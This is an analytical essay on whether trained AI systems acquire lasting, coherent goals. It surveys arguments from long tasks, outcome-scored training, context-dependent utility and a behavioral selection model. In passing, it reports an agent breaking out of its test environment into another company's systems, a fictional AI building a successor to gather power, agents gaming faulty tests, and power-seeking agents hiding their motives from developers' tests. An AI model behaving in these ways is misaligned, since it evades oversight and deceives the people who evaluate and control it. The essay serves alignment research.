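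The economic argument therefore mainly supports expecting AI systems to be competent at assigned tasks. It supports expecting them to have a utility function over states that lasts only as long as the job, unless customers want an agent that pursues one aim for years without new instructions. If systems that checked in every day sold as well as fully independent ones and did the work equally well, the case for expecting long-term goals would be much weaker.

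Shah also doubted in 2019 that reinforcement learning would produce such long-range agents, because training an AI as a chief executive by trial and error seemed to require many complete careers in the job. He later thought reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to very capable AI. This made him more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, though he still didn't think reinforcement learning clearly led to them.

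### Long tasks and single runs

Some people argue that long tasks require an AI system to act coherently, whatever its internal structure. Suppose an agent spends three weeks moving a company's records to new software. If it decides on Monday to keep the old customer numbers and on Thursday to replace them, the records will no longer match. The more actions and kinds of work a task involves, the more the agent has to behave as though it wants a single result. Developers are competing to build systems that can finish longer tasks, so they are selecting for this behaviour.

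However, the goal may belong to a single run rather than to the model. Two copies of one network could write bids for rival builders at the same time. Each copy would work steadily towards winning the contract for its builder, but the network as a whole would have no preference between the builders. Many predictions about risk assume instead that all copies share a lasting goal.

Whether current models have any such goal is disputed. One participant in an online debate argued that models don't act as if they like completing tasks in general, because they try to finish the work they have but don't ask for more or try to get into situations where they would be given more. Another participant cited experiments on the models o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and said that the instructions alone could not explain the models' behaviour but some concern for what happens after the current run could. This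 participant also expected training on tasks lasting weeks to teach models to care about things further ahead.

The distinction would matter less if a single run went on for months, or if copies shared a memory and worked as a team. The run would then be the agent we need to predict. The AI 2027 scenario, which forecasters wrote to show how AI might develop, includes a system of this kind with conflicting drives. It can't decide which of its preferences are its real goals, so it puts off the question and builds a successor to protect it and gather power in the meantime. This illustrates how an agent could seek resources before it has a settled utility function, but the scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely that is.

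Useful work also requires only some kinds of coherence. A company wants an agent that won't abandon its job or empty a bank account because a stranger sends it a clever message. The company has no similar reason to want an agent that can hide a secret aim from developers who control everything it sees. A researcher who trains models to deny knowing certain facts, such as who won the 2024 US election, expects that people will generally be able to get the answer out of them. The researcher also sees no reason why more capable models should be much better at hiding it.

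Developers could test whether training on long tasks gives a model a goal of its own by running separate copies on different jobs with no shared memory. If the copies kept giving up some success at their jobs to bring about the same result, which nobody had asked for, a goal shared across runs would be a good explanation. If nothing like this ever appeared, even as models went on to finish much longer tasks, the argument from long tasks would support little more than the claim that such training makes models competent.

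### Training that scores results

In a 2026 exchange under Shah's essay, one commenter argued that reinforcement learning answers the objection about odd preferences over histories. In almost any training environment that rewards later results, the commenter said, an agent will score lower if it goes in circles, even if it prefers to do so. As evidence, the commenter cited an incident from July 2026. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an agent running on OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it left its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The commenter argued that an agent with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to get that far.

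The reply returned to Shah's point that an argument for dangerous goals needs two parts. The first is a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes, and training that scores results is a perfectly good one. The second is an account of what a very competent agent would do to bring those outcomes about. The reply's writer expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but also thinks that alignment researchers have an important opening because nobody has proved this must happen.

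Which preferences training removes depends on what it scores. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each parcel and loses 1 for every street it drives along. A preference for driving round the block loses the robot 4 points each time, so training will tend to remove it. But a preference for turning left when two routes are equally long doesn't affect the score and may survive. If the company also deducts points for driving past a school at lunchtime, training will give the robot a preference about its route, which is a preference about histories. Scoring results therefore favours utility functions defined over states only to the extent that the score doesn't depend on how a system achieves those results.

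A robot that gets a perfect score in training need not want points. It might care about delivered parcels, satisfied customers or an empty van. It could also understand how rewards shape its habits without wanting more of them. Similarly, a person may turn down a sweet because they know that eating it would be rewarding and so strengthen a bad habit.

The Hugging Face incident is consistent with this account. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had done what it was asked and found a way to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The incident is good evidence that an agent may pursue an assigned result by means its developers would never accept, but it doesn't show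 what the agent would have pursued without the assignment.

This argument would be seriously weakened if agents trained for a long time on results kept habits that regularly lowered their scores, even though they had often tried the better alternative, or if they followed rules of conduct when breaking them would have scored higher.

### Goals that change with the situation

An online essay from 2026 argues that AI agents have utility functions that depend on context. Such an agent values a state s using U(s, c), where c is the situation it is deciding in, rather than a fixed number U(s). For example, it might want ice cream at the shop and lose interest once it gets home.

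In the essay's example, training rewards two agents for reaching D, and the best route runs from A through B and C. One agent wants D from the start and works out the route. The other wants to be at B when it is at A, at C when it is at B, and at D when it is at C. Both follow the best route every time, so scoring their results can't favour one over the other. They would behave differently only if something blocked the route, as with the vacuum cleaner and the chair.

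The essay also has a counting argument. Suppose there are ten states and three contexts, and every value is 0 or 1. There are 2^10, or 1,024, utility functions that ignore the context and 2^30, about a billion, that may depend on it. Only about one in a million of the larger group gives the same values in all three contexts, so an agent with randomly chosen values would almost certainly have goals that change with the context. But training doesn't choose values at random. Functions that ignore context are also shorter to describe, and a bias towards short descriptions could outweigh the greater number of context-dependent functions, as it did for the robot choosing whether to switch off.

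Training can also distinguish between the agents in the example if it blocks different routes on different days. An agent with a separate desire for each place then needs a new desire for every blockage, while the agent that wants D can keep the same goal. Varied training therefore pushes towards a stable goal, but only across the kinds of situation it includes.

The essay's hopeful conclusion is that an AI system trying to take over the world would create situations less and less like its training, so its goals would probably change before it finished. This is possible, but an agent that foresaw the change might try to prevent it. The essay acknowledges this but considers it unlikely, partly because an agent might see the way its values shift as part of who it is. A capable system whose goals change unpredictably could also do a great deal of harm before it abandoned the attempt.

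*Contra “Strong Coherence”* makes a related argument from biology. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, which is about as simple a standard as a training process could have. Yet mammals feel fear, enjoy play and value friendship for its own sake. These drives presumably spread because they helped animals have surviving young, but an animal that enjoys playing isn't calculating how many descendants it will have. A simple standard of selection can thus produce many separate values, whose importance varies with the situation. The essay asks anyone who expects a single fixed goal to point to systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater size, and to explain why people and large AI models don't already have such a goal.

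Learned habits can become better coordinated without merging. One commenter on the essay expected an agent's drives to stop conflicting, at least over things it currently cares about, but didn't expect the agent to turn itself into a utility maximiser in every area of life. That would require it to give up things it values now. Another participant asked whether the people who disagreed would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function, which presumably few would.

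But people who would refuse the pill are still building AI systems, and an AI system with many values might build them too. It could also put a planning program around itself that scores every plan with a fixed function. This would be inefficient, and a terrible idea for most goals, but it is possible. The program would satisfy claim (c) by design, whatever training had done to the network inside it.

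Another commenter suggested that the balance might change as developers use more reinforcement learning. A language model is first trained to predict a wide variety of text, which doesn't reward it for bringing about any particular result. Reinforcement learning then rewards a much narrower range of outcomes. We could check this suggestion by applying the test of claim (b) to copies of one model from successive stages of training. If a short utility function predicted the model's choices in very different situations better at each stage, the case for many separate habits would weaken. If the predictions improved only in situations like those in training, that would fit the theory of context-dependent goals.

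### Several motives for the same behaviour

The December 2025 post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI system as a collection of patterns that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that the training process rewards, so we can compare possible motives by asking how well an agent with each motive would have done in training.

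Suppose developers train a coding agent on problems with ten tests each, and one test in every set contains an error, so correct code fails it. An agent that writes correct code passes nine tests. An agent that also satisfies the faulty test passes ten. The developers then run an experiment in which they credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. The table compares four motives:

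| What the agent wants | Faulty test | Reward for something harmful | In use, with no more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | Satisfies it | Accepts | Probably acts as though it might still be in training |
| Power in the long term, for some distant goal | Satisfies it | Probably declines, to hide its motive | Looks for ways to gain power |
| To pass tests when coding and please people when chatting | Satisfies it | Depends on which habit the offer triggers | Probably much the same as in training, if the situations are similar |
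| What the developers intended | Writes correct code and fails it | Declines | Follows instructions |

The motives in the top three rows earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the training record which one the agent has. They differ greatly as utility functions. An agent that seeks power to reach a distant goal has a utility function over future states, which may be very short. An agent that wants reward may also have a short utility function, but it concerns the agent's own scores. The mixture of habits has no single aim, though a list of a few habits and their triggers could still be brief. Anthropic researchers found such a mixture in an experimental model that cared about gaming its rewards when coding but behaved well in conversation.

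When several motives fit the training equally well, which one a system learns depends on other considerations. A general motive, such as wanting reward, may need fewer of the network's parameters than a separate habit for every situation. Many different distant goals would lead an agent to seek power, which favours distant goals if we count the possible motives. Habits, however, are quicker to act on, because the agent doesn't have to work out how passing a test will help it years from now. The text a language model learned from before reinforcement learning also matters.

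The variety of training matters most for claim (b). When a coding agent with only local habits meets a new kind of problem, it may know what would earn a higher reward but have no habit that makes it act on that knowledge. Training will then strengthen any more general motive that makes it act. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each may be enough to get nearly the highest score, and training then stops pushing the agent towards a general goal.

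Developers also test their models before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This works against an agent that openly seeks reward, since the experiment with the harmful offer would expose it. It works less well against an agent that seeks power and knows it is being tested. If developers can't tell a cooperative agent from one that is hiding its aims, testing could remove the desire for reward but leave the more dangerous desire for power.

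An AI system will not necessarily have the motive that earns the most reward. Many current models finish training without using tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them. A model penalised early on for a crude trick may never discover a subtle version that works. Allowing for such cases is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a motive that kept its influence through long training even though the agent had repeatedly earned more by doing something else.

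A May 2026 follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges a larger omission, which is that the theory doesn't cover what happens when an AI system thinks about its own motives. Such reflection might turn out to be the main influence on those motives. The theory also leaves out culture. Much of what people want comes from other people and was never subject to natural selection in our distant ancestors. AI systems that share memories and keep learning after release could change one another's motives in a similar way. These changes might trigger Grace's self-reform, but they might equally spread a habit that makes a system less consistent.
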